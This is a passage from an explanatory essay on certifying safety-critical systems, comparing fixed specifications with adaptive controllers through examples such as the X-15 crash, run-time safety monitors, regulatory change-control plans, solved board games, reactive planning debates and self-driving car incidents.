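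Engineers can also test narrow systems separately. If two components each have 1,000 relevant cases and affect each other only through a signal with a fixed meaning, 2,000 tests can cover both. If each can alter how the other behaves, engineers may have to test all 1,000,000 combinations. Separate testing works less well in what Rueß and Burton call complex systems, where the parts interact to produce behaviour that nobody could predict by studying each part alone. Keeping each component's behaviour fixed doesn't remove that problem, but it stops new interactions from appearing after the tests.

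Fixed components are also easier to replace. A railway can swap an old track circuit for a new one that sends the same signal without changing the warning logic. If the warning logic had learned to compensate for the old circuit's quirks, a better circuit could make the crossing less safe. Kriuk accepts that adaptive systems threaten this advantage, since a component that changes its own behaviour no longer has a fixed interface. He adds that a specialist system uses less computing power than a general one for the same performance, if the task is narrow and doesn't change.

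That proviso matters because a fixed system can become dangerous when its surroundings change. Suppose a crossing's approach circuits give drivers 30 seconds' warning of a train at 100 kilometres an hour. If the railway starts running trains at 150, the same circuits give 20 seconds. Kriuk points out that people have to notice such changes and correct for them, which is slow, expensive and prone to mistakes. A safety engineer can reply that the railway knows when it raises the speed limit and can lengthen the circuits first. That is a good reply for planned changes, but a weaker one for gradual changes that no one is watching for.

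### When the specification is wrong

A controller can pass every step of the DO-178C method and still be dangerous if its specification is wrong. The crossing controller's requirements omit the stalled lorry, so there is no code for that case to trace and no missing test to find, and its test coverage can still be complete.

Rueß and Burton describe a proposed alternative to step-by-step aviation standards that separates three conditions. The system must do what it is supposed to do in foreseeable circumstances, people must have correctly recorded what it is supposed to do, and it must not cause unacceptable harm. Tracing and coverage deal mainly with the first condition, and engineers have other methods for the other two.

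One is hazard analysis, which starts from the harm and works back to its causes. An engineer who asks how a train could hit something on this crossing will probably think of the lorry, and can then add a requirement for an obstacle detector. Asking what the controller does when a train is coming would never bring the lorry to mind. In aviation, this analysis comes before the software requirements and sets the level from A to E.

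Engineers also validate the requirements, which means checking that they are the right ones, whereas verification means checking that the software meets them. They can ask train drivers and signallers to review the requirements, try them in a simulator and compare them with records of past accidents. This tests the specification itself, but it relies on what those people know and what those records contain.

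Redundancy, or having more than one means of protection, reduces some of the remaining risk. If one train detector misses 1 train in 10,000 and a second fails independently at the same rate, both will miss the same train about once in 100 million. But a second controller doesn't help if it is built to the same wrong specification, because both will ignore the same lorry every time. The second channel's specification has to define the danger differently, for example by using radar to react to any large object on the rails.

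Rueß and Burton describe a version of this for AI, in which a run-time monitor checks each action the AI proposes and switches to a simpler, safe controller if the action looks dangerous. Developers build the monitor and the switch by traditional methods. They only need to specify the states in which the car is safe, which is a much shorter specification than one for good driving. But Rueß and Burton caution that engineers still know very little about how to construct such a set of states systematically.

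They also think that restricting AI to fit the old standards works only for a rather small class of systems and gives up the autonomy and learning that make AI useful. For the safety engineer, this is no objection if the task belongs to that class. Level crossings do, because railway engineers have had more than a century of accidents to learn the requirements from. A new kind of machine in a new setting has no such record, so its designers have to foresee hazards like the stalled lorry before they occur.

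## The case for assuring systems that adapt

Designers can study accident records, consult experts, run simulations and still miss a hazard. Sifakis (2018), in *System Design in the Era of IoT*, argues that nobody can in practice foresee every hazard when designing a modern safety-critical system. If so, a machine limited to responses its designers chose beforehand will sooner or later meet a hazard it has no response to.

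Designers of automated systems have usually analysed the dangerous situations they can think of, built in responses to some of them and left the rest to a human operator. An autopilot with fixed behaviour can be part of a very safe aircraft because a pilot takes over when something unexpected happens, but a driverless taxi has nobody to take over. Sifakis concludes that if designers remove the human operator, the machine must adapt in their place.

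The argument is good because it shows that the safety record of fixed systems is partly due to people who coped with whatever the designers left out. Even at a level crossing, a train driver who sees a stalled lorry in time can brake.

A system may also need to adapt because its surroundings change. Sifakis reports that aircraft makers buy and store enough microprocessors for an estimated 50 years of production so that they never have to change an approved design, but nobody can keep a city's streets the same for that long. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National Science Foundation, also holds that control systems must respond to new threats "without explicit pre-specification". It makes a similar point about medicine, where any new patient may differ from those in the training data.

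Sifakis would therefore not try to guarantee everything at design time. A controller would monitor the system, update its model of how the system behaves, and steer the system away from harm. Designers would still record which properties they had proved beforehand and which they had left for the controller to enforce during use. An authority would then need evidence of how the system adapts, as well as how it behaves on the day of approval. Flight-control engineers have argued the longest about what that evidence could be.

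### A table of settings for an aircraft

A flight controller compares the motion the pilot wants with the aircraft's actual motion, and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. A number called the gain sets how far the surfaces move for a given difference. The same movement has a much larger effect in fast flight through dense air than in thin air, so a single gain rarely suits a whole flight.

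The common solution is gain scheduling. *Closing the Certification Gaps in Adaptive Flight Control Software* (Jacklin, 2008) describes it as the most widespread form of adaptive flight control in use at the time. Engineers work out suitable gains for a grid of airspeeds, altitudes and aircraft configurations, and store them in a table. In flight, the computer looks up the gains for the current conditions. The table might hold a gain of 0.4 for fast flight at low altitude and 1.6 for slow flight at high altitude.

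In gain scheduling, designers choose every controller setting in advance, so the behaviour is pre-specified, although engineers often call it adaptive. This makes it easier to approve, because the controller is fixed at any one flight condition and engineers can test it there. According to Jacklin, the method can handle virtually any predefined set of flight conditions if the grid is fine enough.

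Damage is much harder to tabulate. Suppose the table has 100 flight conditions and the aircraft has five control surfaces, each of which might keep anywhere from 0% to 100% of its normal effect. In steps of 10%, that makes 11^5 combinations of damage for each flight condition, or about 16 million entries in all. The table would still leave out bent wings and failing engines, and Jacklin points out that the list of possible damage is infinite. The computer would also have trouble choosing a row. It can measure airspeed directly, but no ordinary instrument shows that the left aileron, a surface that rolls the aircraft, has lost 40% of its effect.

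### Changing the settings in flight

An adaptive controller works out new settings from the errors it measures. A very simple version could use this rule several times a second:

new gain = old gain + 0.1 × (roll rate wanted − roll rate achieved)

Suppose a pilot holds the stick steady to command a roll rate of 10 degrees a second, which the undamaged aircraft achieves with a gain of 1. Damage then halves the effect of the ailerons.

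| Step | Gain | Roll rate achieved | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 8.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 9.375 | 0.625 |

The gain approaches 2, which exactly makes up for the damage, although nobody has told the controller what broke.

Designers have to choose the rule's multiplier carefully. If it were 0.4 instead of 0.1, the gain would alternate between 1 and 3, and the aircraft would lurch between 5 and 15 degrees a second for as long as the pilot held the stick. Jacklin reports the same problem in real systems, where fast adaptation often leads to rapid oscillation.

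Another difficulty is that a controller adapts only in response to errors. While the pilot asks for no roll, the error is zero and the gain stays at 1, so the controller has not adapted to the damage when the pilot needs to turn. Engineers can add small disturbances to keep the controller adapting, but these make the aircraft fly less steadily.

### The X-15

NASA and the US Air Force flew the X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, from 1959 to 1968. One of the three aircraft built had an adaptive controller called the MH-96. A typical flight lasted about twelve minutes and could go from dense air to the edge of space and back, which made it a severe test of any controller.

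The MH-96 kept its gain as high as it safely could. Unlike the simple rule above, it used oscillation to decide when to change the gain. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that it monitored its own output at the frequencies where instability was likely to begin. If the oscillation there exceeded a set threshold, it lowered the gain, and otherwise it raised it.

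NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) gives a largely favourable account of the controller's 65 flights. Engineers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics to design the controller. When they coated one side of the tail with experimental heat-resistant material, making it an inch thicker than the other side, the handling did not change. In a simulator, the controller kept the aircraft flyable with stability settings that made it uncontrollable without help. Pilots preferred the controller to the fixed-gain system during re-entry, when conditions changed fastest, but rated the two about the same elsewhere.

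The same report describes the controller's faults. Electrical noise and abrupt pilot commands could make it change the gain at the wrong moment. On two flights the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll, because the tail surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and pitch control had used all their available movement.

On 15 November 1967, the adaptive X-15 crashed and killed its pilot, Major Michael Adams. Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* reconstructs the flight second by second. One minute after launch, the motor of a wingtip experiment began to spark and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had required that equipment to be tested in flight conditions. Adams had no reliable control during the disturbance, and the aircraft drifted sideways while ground controllers told him he was in good shape.

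The aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and almost five times the speed of sound, according to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*. Adams came out of the spin into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the adaptive controller began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move, and 17 seconds after that the aircraft started to break up. Barshi and colleagues conclude that these oscillations produced the forces that destroyed the aircraft.

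So the controller did not start the accident, but it probably removed any chance Adams had of surviving it. Barshi and colleagues note that the MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near its maximum gain, and they think the flight could very likely have been saved if ground control had aborted it when the first malfunctions appeared. According to an older NASA account, the accident board made two major recommendations, neither of which concerned the adaptive controller. They were a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening of pilots for vertigo.

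*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only fatal crash of an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The two X-15s with fixed gains made 134 flights without a fatal crash, but this is weak evidence against adaptation, because they would have had about a 1 in 8 chance of doing so even if every X-15 flight had carried a 1 in 65 risk of a fatal crash. The last 24 seconds of Flight 3-65 are much better evidence, because they show a specific way an adaptive controller can make a recoverable aircraft unrecoverable.

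### Later designs and tests

Dydek and colleagues asked whether a modern adaptive controller would have saved the aircraft. They simulated the X-15 with its original controller, the MH-96, and modelled the electrical fault as one tail surface losing 80% of its effectiveness. The simulated aircraft drifted, spun and dived much as the real one had. When they replaced the MH-96 with their own design, the aircraft recovered and completed its manoeuvre. They conclude that every X-15 flight would have ended safely with a modern controller.

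That conclusion goes too far. Their model could not reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin, and they say it probably becomes inaccurate soon after the dive begins. They also designed the new controller after studying the accident, explicitly for weakened surfaces and limited surface movement. Handling this failure isn't developer-aware generalisation in Chollet's terms, because the developers had already seen the test. The result does show that engineers can correct the MH-96's known weaknesses without giving up adaptation.

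Pavlock, Larson and Less report in *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research* that NASA completed flight tests of adaptive control on a full-size F-18 fighter, aiming to make aircraft safer after events such as structural damage. In such tests, engineers can simulate damage in software, for instance by weakening a control surface's response, and the pilot can switch the fault off if the controller performs badly. This makes the tests safe to fly, but they cover only the kinds of damage that engineers thought to program.

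NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* reports that the planned control system for the agency's Space Launch System rocket borrows concepts from the X-15's old controller.

### Whether today's tests say anything about tomorrow

When Jacklin wrote in 2008, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight controller for civil airspace. He reviewed 25 items required under the aviation software guidelines and judged six of them harder to provide for adaptive systems, including the requirements and the test cases. Engineers can precisely specify the stability margin an ordinary controller must have, but they find it much harder to specify how well an aircraft should fly after damage that nobody has described. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a 2015 study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption that a system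 can be completely specified in advance. Rueß and Burton also found this assumption in current standards.

The underlying objection is that test results may no longer apply once a system's settings change. In the example above, testing the roll controller with a gain of 1 does not directly show how it will behave with a gain of 2.

Defenders of adaptive systems can point out that tests of fixed systems also go out of date, because trains get faster or streets change while the system stays the same. But adaptive systems still have this problem, and their engineers must also deal with unexpected changes in the system itself.

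A better answer is to prove that the rule for changing the settings reduces the error across a range of damage. Let b be the share of their normal effect that the ailerons keep, so that b is 1 in an undamaged aircraft and 0.5 in the example. With a multiplier of 0.1 and a steady command of 10 degrees a second, each step of the rule multiplies the error by 1 − b. If b is 0.5, the error halves at each step. If b is 0.2, it shrinks by a fifth, so it moves toward zero more slowly. The error shrinks for every value of b between 0 and 2, so the proof covers infinitely many degrees of damage, more than any table could list.

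The proof fails if damage has reversed the effect of the ailerons, because b is then negative and the controller increases the error at every step. The proof also leaves out delays and the limits on how far a surface can move, and such limits were partly responsible for the X-15's troubles. Dydek and colleagues include limits on surface movement in their proof of stability. Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling*, combine a gain schedule with an adaptive part and prove that the aircraft's motion stays within bounds if commands change slowly enough. With such results, designers can describe the kinds of case the controller can handle instead of listing each case, but they still have to foresee those kinds.

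This approach suits controllers that adjust a few numbers by a known formula. Engineers have no comparable proof for a large neural network that keeps learning to drive, so they have looked for ways to limit the harm that such learning can do.

### A simple guard on a complex controller

The run-time monitor that Rueß and Burton describe limits that harm by switching from the learning controller to a simple, fully checked fallback. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) describe this as separating a controller's capability from its authority. The learning controller can be as capable as its developers can make it, but it controls the machine only while certain conditions hold.

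A self-driving car might use a learning system to drive and emergency braking as its fallback. At 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour), the car needs about 33 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 6 metres per second every second. If the monitor checks the road ten times a second and the brakes take 0.4 seconds to respond, the car may travel another 10 metres before braking starts. The monitor must therefore trigger the brakes when a stationary obstacle is about 43 metres ahead.

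If the obstacle is further away than that at one check, the car cannot come too close to stop before the next check takes effect. At the next check, the monitor either brakes or leaves the learning system in control, and the same reasoning applies again, and so on for the whole journey. The only assumption about the learning system is that it can't speed up much in a tenth of a second, so the reasoning holds however much the system has learned since the tests. This is the strongest reply to the objection about tomorrow.

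The guarantee fails if the car is somewhere the fallback can't keep it safe. On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 metres per second each second. It would then need 110 metres to stop, and a monitor set for dry roads would let it hit the obstacle at about 59 kilometres an hour. If a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead, even the right limit doesn't help, because the car is already too close to stop. Stopping can also be dangerous in itself, for example on a level crossing.

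Choosing the limit is also a problem. Engineers could use 110 metres in all weathers, but the car would then brake constantly in ordinary traffic and other drivers might run into it. *Science of Safe AI* warns that designing for exaggerated worst cases can make a system so cautious that it becomes less safe. Zheng and colleagues suggest testing to find where a system begins to fail and setting some limits accordingly, but they caution that such a limit provides evidence rather than a guarantee.

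The monitor also needs accurate data on where the obstacle is. If the car's cameras miss a pedestrian and the monitor relies on the same cameras, it won't detect the problem. *Science of Safe AI* identifies this as a basic limitation of monitoring, since nobody supplies the correct answer while the system is running. A separate radar would help, provided it doesn't miss the same pedestrians.

In *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, Rushby describes a design in which a certified controller takes over whenever an untrusted one reaches the edge of a safe region. This works while the aircraft is intact, but after serious damage the certified controller may no longer be able to fly it. The takeover then has to be disabled just when adaptation matters most, and something must decide that the aircraft is damaged. Rushby thinks nobody could certify an automatic switch, and that pilots would never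 use a manual one. The X-15 gives some support to the second point. Barshi and colleagues find that Adams was supposed to disengage the adaptive controller when he changed to a different control stick, and apparently forgot.

### Approving changes in advance

Regulators can also limit how a system may change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts predetermined change control plans for medical devices. A manufacturer submits the plan with the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application for each. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to accept these plans, and two years later the FDA published final guidance on them for devices that use AI.

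In a plan, the manufacturer describes the intended changes, sets out how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan would state which images the company will use, how many tumours the new version must find in a separate set of test images, and that the company will not release a version that finds fewer. The company could not use this plan to make the software detect broken bones instead.

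The FDA's guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that people install, so it does not rule out learning in service. But a plan can also cover a series of frozen models, each replacing the last after passing its tests. When the FDA first proposed such plans in 2019, it noted that the AI devices it had authorised were typically "locked", meaning they did not learn in use.

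The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. Providers of high-risk AI systems must assess them against the Act's requirements before putting them on the market, and must repeat the assessment after any substantial modification. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. There is little experience of how authorities will apply this rule because the duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

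Under both schemes, the designers specify in advance which changes are allowed and what evidence each one needs, rather than specifying every response. This is a sensible compromise for changes that people can anticipate, such as new scanners. It helps less with an unforeseen hazard, because the plan is unlikely to include the necessary change.

Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a version passes by luck. Suppose a retrained version that is no better than the old one has a 5% chance of passing the test. If a company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Using fresh test data for each version would not remove this problem unless the company also made the test stricter or counted its failed attempts. *Science of Safe AI* calls for better statistical methods for this situation, in which developers keep retraining medical models as new patient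 data arrive.

### Keeping the evidence up to date

Zheng and colleagues think approval based only on a snapshot taken before use is poorly suited to systems that change. They propose continuous assurance cases. An assurance case, or safety case, is a structured argument that links each claim about a system's safety to the evidence for it. Rushby (2009) argued earlier, in *A Safety-Case Approach for Certifying Adaptive Systems*, that standards work well in conservative fields, where they can incorporate lessons from previous systems, but are likely to work less well where technology changes faster than experience accumulates.

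In a continuous case, engineers also record the assumptions behind each piece of evidence and check them during use. Suppose a company bases its claim that its cars stop for pedestrians on tests under orange street lamps, and a city then installs white ones. No car has hit anyone, but the company can no longer rely on those tests at night, so it might restrict night driving until it has repeated them under the new lamps. If the company replaces only the camera software, and the new version meets the same stated requirements, it may need to recheck only the software rather than the whole car.

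This is a better response to change than waiting for an accident, and it would help with fixed systems too. A railway that kept such a case would have a record that its warning times assume trains travel at no more than 100 kilometres an hour. But the method works only for assumptions that someone has written down and can check. Zheng and colleagues present it as a research agenda, and one of the unsolved problems they list is how to combine proofs, test results and operating records into one justified claim about a whole system.

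Evidence about rare disasters also builds up slowly from experience in use. Sifakis says an aircraft is expected to fail no more than about once in a billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles running day and night would need 114 years to accumulate that many hours. The vehicles' hours can be added together if they all run the same software, but if each has learned something different, an hour's safe driving by one is weaker evidence about the others.

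A company can avoid this by collecting data from the whole fleet, training one new version, testing it and installing it everywhere. The vehicles then share a record again, but none of them adapts between updates. Periodic updates are fast enough to deal with new street lamps, but not to help an aircraft that has just lost part of a wing.

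## Whether a specification can cover everything that happens

Engineers who would certify only fixed behaviour need a specification that covers everything the machine will meet, but those who would let machines adapt doubt that anyone can write one. For a few tasks, most clearly board games, people have written such a specification and then worked out the right responses.

### Games that people have solved

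A few pages of rules specify checkers (draughts) completely. They define every legal move and every way a game can end, so each position is a win, a loss or a draw with best play, even if nobody yet knows which. Solving a game means finding these results, and researchers usually do this by working backwards from final positions.

A much smaller game shows the method. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

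| Counters left | Player about to move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has lost | The opponent took the last counter |
| 1 or 2 | Wins | Can take everything |
| 3 | Loses | Every move leaves 1 or 2 |
| 4 or 5 | Wins | Can leave 3 |
| 6 | Loses | Every move leaves 4 or 5 |

Each row depends only on the rows above it. *Compressed Game Solving* (2024) describes the general procedure, called retrograde analysis. A position is a win if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and a loss if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. A program applies these two rules until it can label no more positions, and the remaining positions are draws.

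Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007), in *Checkers Is Solved*, began with every position with one piece on the board, then two, and so on up to ten. This gave them a table of 39 trillion positions, which they compressed into 237 gigabytes. They then searched forwards from the opening until every line of play they needed reached the table, and proved that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. Computers had been working on the problem almost continuously since 1989.

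Even the checkers solution is not a complete table. Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that a full table would take about 10^18 bytes, or a million one-terabyte disks. They stored only about ten million positions from the forward search, and the program recalculates the rest on request, taking roughly two minutes per search. The program can never lose, but the proof doesn't necessarily show how to win if the opponent blunders. Researchers call this a weak solution, whereas a strong solution gives the result of every possible position. Connect Four has a strong solution, according to *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024). *Othello is Solved* (2023) presents a weak solution for Othello and treats a strong one as out of reach.

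Chess has been strongly solved only for endings with few pieces. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof for the chess site Lichess, reports that the full seven-piece tables took five months to generate. In one position, White needs 517 moves to force a winning capture, a sequence no human expert would have written down as advice. Lichess' *Op1* describes a newer set of tables for eight pieces.

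| Positions | Number | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers, up to 10 pieces | 3.9 × 10^13 | 237 GB |
| Chess, 7 pieces | 4.2 × 10^14 | 18.4 TB |
| Chess, 8 pieces with two pawns in each other's way | 5.0 × 10^14 | 69 TB |
| Chess, all 8-piece positions | 3.8 × 10^16 | Not built |
| Checkers, all positions | 5 × 10^20 | Not built |
| Chess, all positions | 10^40 to 10^50 | Not built |

The eight-piece tables cover only 1.3% of legal eight-piece positions, but about half of those that come up in real games. So tabulating a small, well-chosen share of possible cases can cover a large share of those that arise in practice.

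That share has to be chosen carefully, though, because an omission can make entries elsewhere wrong. A pawn that reaches the far side of the board nearly always becomes a queen, but the player may choose a rook, bishop or knight. To tabulate king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn, a program needs 175 other eight-piece tables to cover the possible promotions. If it considers only promotions to queen, it needs 8, but Lichess warns that some of its results will then be wrong. The designers of the new tables avoided the problem by choosing positions in which the two facing pawns can't promote until someone makes a capture, which leads to a seven-piece table that already exists.

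Three features of these games make complete solutions possible. The rules are fixed, so no new kind of move can appear during the calculation. The players see the whole board, and anything else that matters, such as whether a position has occurred before, is in the record of moves. The rules also define winning, so a program can check its results without human judgment. The tables have no entry for a spectator knocking the board over, but nobody counts that as a defect because it isn't part of the game.

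### Storing a reaction to every situation

In the late 1980s, AI researchers argued about whether robots could work from something similar. Schoppers (1987), in *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, proposed that a planning program start from a goal and work out in advance a reaction to every situation the robot might be in. The robot would repeatedly check its sensors and react. If something undid its work, it would be in a different situation, for which it already had a reaction.

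Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, replied that almost all such plans are too large to store, however cleverly someone encodes them. His argument counts plans and then counts the circuits that could hold them:

1. A robot with n yes-or-no sensors can be in 2^n situations, if every combination of readings can occur.
2. If it has a switches to turn on or off, it has 2^a possible responses in each situation. There are therefore (2^a)^(2^n) different plans.
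3. Suppose the robot stores its plan as a circuit of g gates, each with two inputs. There are 16 types of gate, and each gate input and each switch can take its signal from any of the g gates or n sensors. That allows at most 16^g × (g + n)^(2g + a) circuits.
4. A circuit carries out only one plan. To have a circuit for every plan, g has to be large enough for the number in step 3 to reach the number in step 2, so it must grow roughly as fast as 2^n.

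With 20 sensors and one switch, there are 2^1,048,576 plans but only about 2^24,000 circuits of 1,000 gates, so only a tiny fraction of the plans fit in a circuit that size. About 31,000 gates would be enough, and a circuit that size is easy to build. But each extra sensor nearly doubles the number of gates needed, which reaches about 7 × 10^27 with 100 sensors.

Making the responses cruder doesn't help much. The requirement still grows exponentially even if the circuit only has to decide whether to act, which is the one-switch case.

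Ginsberg noticed that his argument might also count against planning programs, since a computer running one is also a collection of gates. He answered that people do solve planning problems by "figuring out what to do", and that he expected machines to manage it too, because the world is fairly predictable. He did not dispute that designers could prepare for all the reasonably likely situations, or "even for all the vaguely likely ones", but he denied that they could prepare for every situation.

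### What structure saves

Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, focused on the point about predictability. Ginsberg's count shows that an arbitrary function needs an enormous circuit, but Chapman saw no reason to think that acting sensibly is an arbitrary function. Seeing and bookkeeping aren't. If the count applied to them, vision would be impossible because there are too many arrangements of pixels, and no company could process its accounts.

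Ginsberg's example was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake", which involves more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Chapman took a day to write a program that does this with 45 blocks, for which he counts 45!, or about 10^56, arrangements. The program, which he called Blockhead but which is unrelated to Block's conversation machine, makes its decisions with a circuit of 152 gates.

The program copies a visible stack of blocks, the model, using a few markers that each point to a place in the image. It finds the bottom block of the model and another block with the same letter, then moves a marker up from that second block to check whether anything is on top. If so, it puts the top block on the table and checks again. Once the matching block is clear, the program adds it to the copy, moves up one place in the model and repeats the routine. It never needs a description of how the other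 blocks are arranged, so nearly all of the 10^56 differences have no effect on what it does.

The figure of 152 gates understates the program's size, because it leaves out the visual system that finds the blocks and reads their letters. Chapman admits that this part was unrealistic and took its information directly from the simulation. Ginsberg had complained about similar help in another researcher's solution, which relied on sensors designed for that problem. Still, Chapman's visual routines don't have to grow with the number of arrangements, so he did refute the claim that this task is too big for a reactive system.

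Schoppers's *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (1989) defends using more storage to get faster responses. In *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994), he objects that Ginsberg's count treats the sensors as independent, although most combinations of readings can't occur. A world of N blocks has about N^N states, but Schoppers's plans grow only as N^3. For 45 blocks, that means a size on the order of 91,000 rather than 10^74. Most of the saving comes from variables. A single rule about "whatever is on top of the block I want" replaces separate rules for every block that might be there.

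Neither side had proved anything about planning problems that do have structure. In 1996, Jonsson and Bäckström's *On the Size of Reactive Plans* showed that, assuming a conjecture most complexity theorists accept, no universal plan for some quite simple planning problems can be small, fast and sure to reach the goal whenever it is reachable, all at once. The other two requirements are easy to meet if the plan can be large or slow, since a designer can use a gigantic table that responds quickly or a short program that works out the whole problem again before each move.

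Ginsberg was right that no general method will compress every plan, but the number of situations is still a poor guide to how much anyone has to specify, as Chapman argued. Their positions ended up closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (1989) begins with a distinction Ginsberg thinks they all accept, between plans that cover every situation and stored plans that cover only some.

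Everyone in the dispute took the goal as given, which matters more for safety than the size of the circuit. Ginsberg imagines trying to stack blocks while a baby keeps moving them. He might carry two blocks at once, or lock the baby in the bathroom, and whether locking the baby up is acceptable depends on facts such as whose baby it is. He used the example to show how many facts can affect a decision. It also shows that "put these blocks on top of each other" is an incomplete specification, since a robot that locked up a stranger's baby to get the blocks stacked would still have met it.

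### Known and unknown dangers on the road

Rueß and Burton call a setting like this an open context, meaning nobody can describe it fully enough to define the right behaviour for every set of conditions. Among open contexts, engineers have spent the most effort on public roads.

Carmakers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It assumes that the car would be safe if everything worked as intended. ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), which covers functions that depend on complex sensors and algorithms, drops that assumption. It deals with cars that have no such fault but are still dangerous because the specification left something out or the technology isn't good enough.

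The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024) explains that they come from two distinctions, whether a scenario leads to hazardous behaviour and whether the engineers know about it:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: the car copes, and engineers know it | Area 2: engineers know of the danger and can work on it |
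| Unknown | Area 4: the car would cope, but nobody has checked | Area 3: nobody has thought of it, and the car would not cope |

Engineers try to shrink both hazardous areas. They can test Area 2 one scenario at a time, but nobody can write a test for a scenario nobody has thought of, so they search for new ones with long test drives and simulations. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) covers several methods for generating unknown dangerous scenarios, including one that varies the details of a partly described scene. That method can reveal that a car copes with a cyclist at 15 kilometres an hour but not at 25. It won't produce a cyclist carrying a mirror unless somebody has included mirrors among the details.

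The standard therefore doesn't require a complete specification. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), developers must show that the risk from unknown scenarios stays within a limit they set beforehand, and must keep checking that estimate once the cars are in use. They can base the limit on accident statistics. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the underlying principle, which is that the risk should be no greater than that of a competent human driver or of the system being replaced.

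### What two crashes revealed

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was travelling at about 20 metres a second, so it was then more than 100 metres away, and hard braking would have stopped it in well under half that distance.

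The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her earlier positions with each change, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to prevent braking at false alarms, and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was looking at a phone. The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors.

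Uber's specification thus relied on pedestrians crossing where they should and on the operator watching. Jaywalking is familiar to any pedestrian, so its omission did not reflect a limit on what people can foresee.

The Cruise accident in San Francisco was harder to foresee. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. Cruise told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, in its recall report that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact and followed its procedure for leaving the traffic lane. The company changed the software on 950 cars so that they would remain stopped after such a collision.

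Pulling over after a minor collision is sensible, and many drivers are taught to do it. The procedure depended on the car having identified what it had hit and on nobody being underneath. A human driver wouldn't need a separate rule about people under the car, because anyone who had just hit a pedestrian and lost sight of her would get out and look.

### Dark traffic lights and school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, encountered a different kind of gap on 20 December 2025, when a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Its engineers had foreseen dark traffic lights. The cars treat them as four-way stops, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many cars asked for confirmation at once that the replies were slow, and stationary cars blocked streets. The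 company paused the service, then announced that it would give the cars information about power failures so that they could proceed more decisively.

The response was reasonable for a single car at a single junction, but the specification did not cover hundreds of cars requesting help in the same hour. A table indexed by one car's history has no row for that situation, because the problem came from what all the other cars were doing.

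The rule on school buses is clear. American drivers must generally stop for a bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. By late November 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 times that Waymo cars illegally passed its buses. Waymo recalled the software on about 3,000 vehicles in December, but the district reported further violations after the company had started changing the software, and the NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The problem seems to be mainly in recognising when the rule applies. After an earlier incident in Atlanta, Waymo said its car had approached from a driveway that the bus was partly blocking, where the lights and stop arm weren't visible. In ISO 21448's terms, this looks more like insufficient performance than an insufficient specification, and a longer list of rules wouldn't fix it.

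These failures are compatible with a very good overall record. Researchers at Waymo (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or death (95% confidence interval 39% to 99%). The company's figures for 127 million miles, up to September 2025, show a reduction of about 90%.

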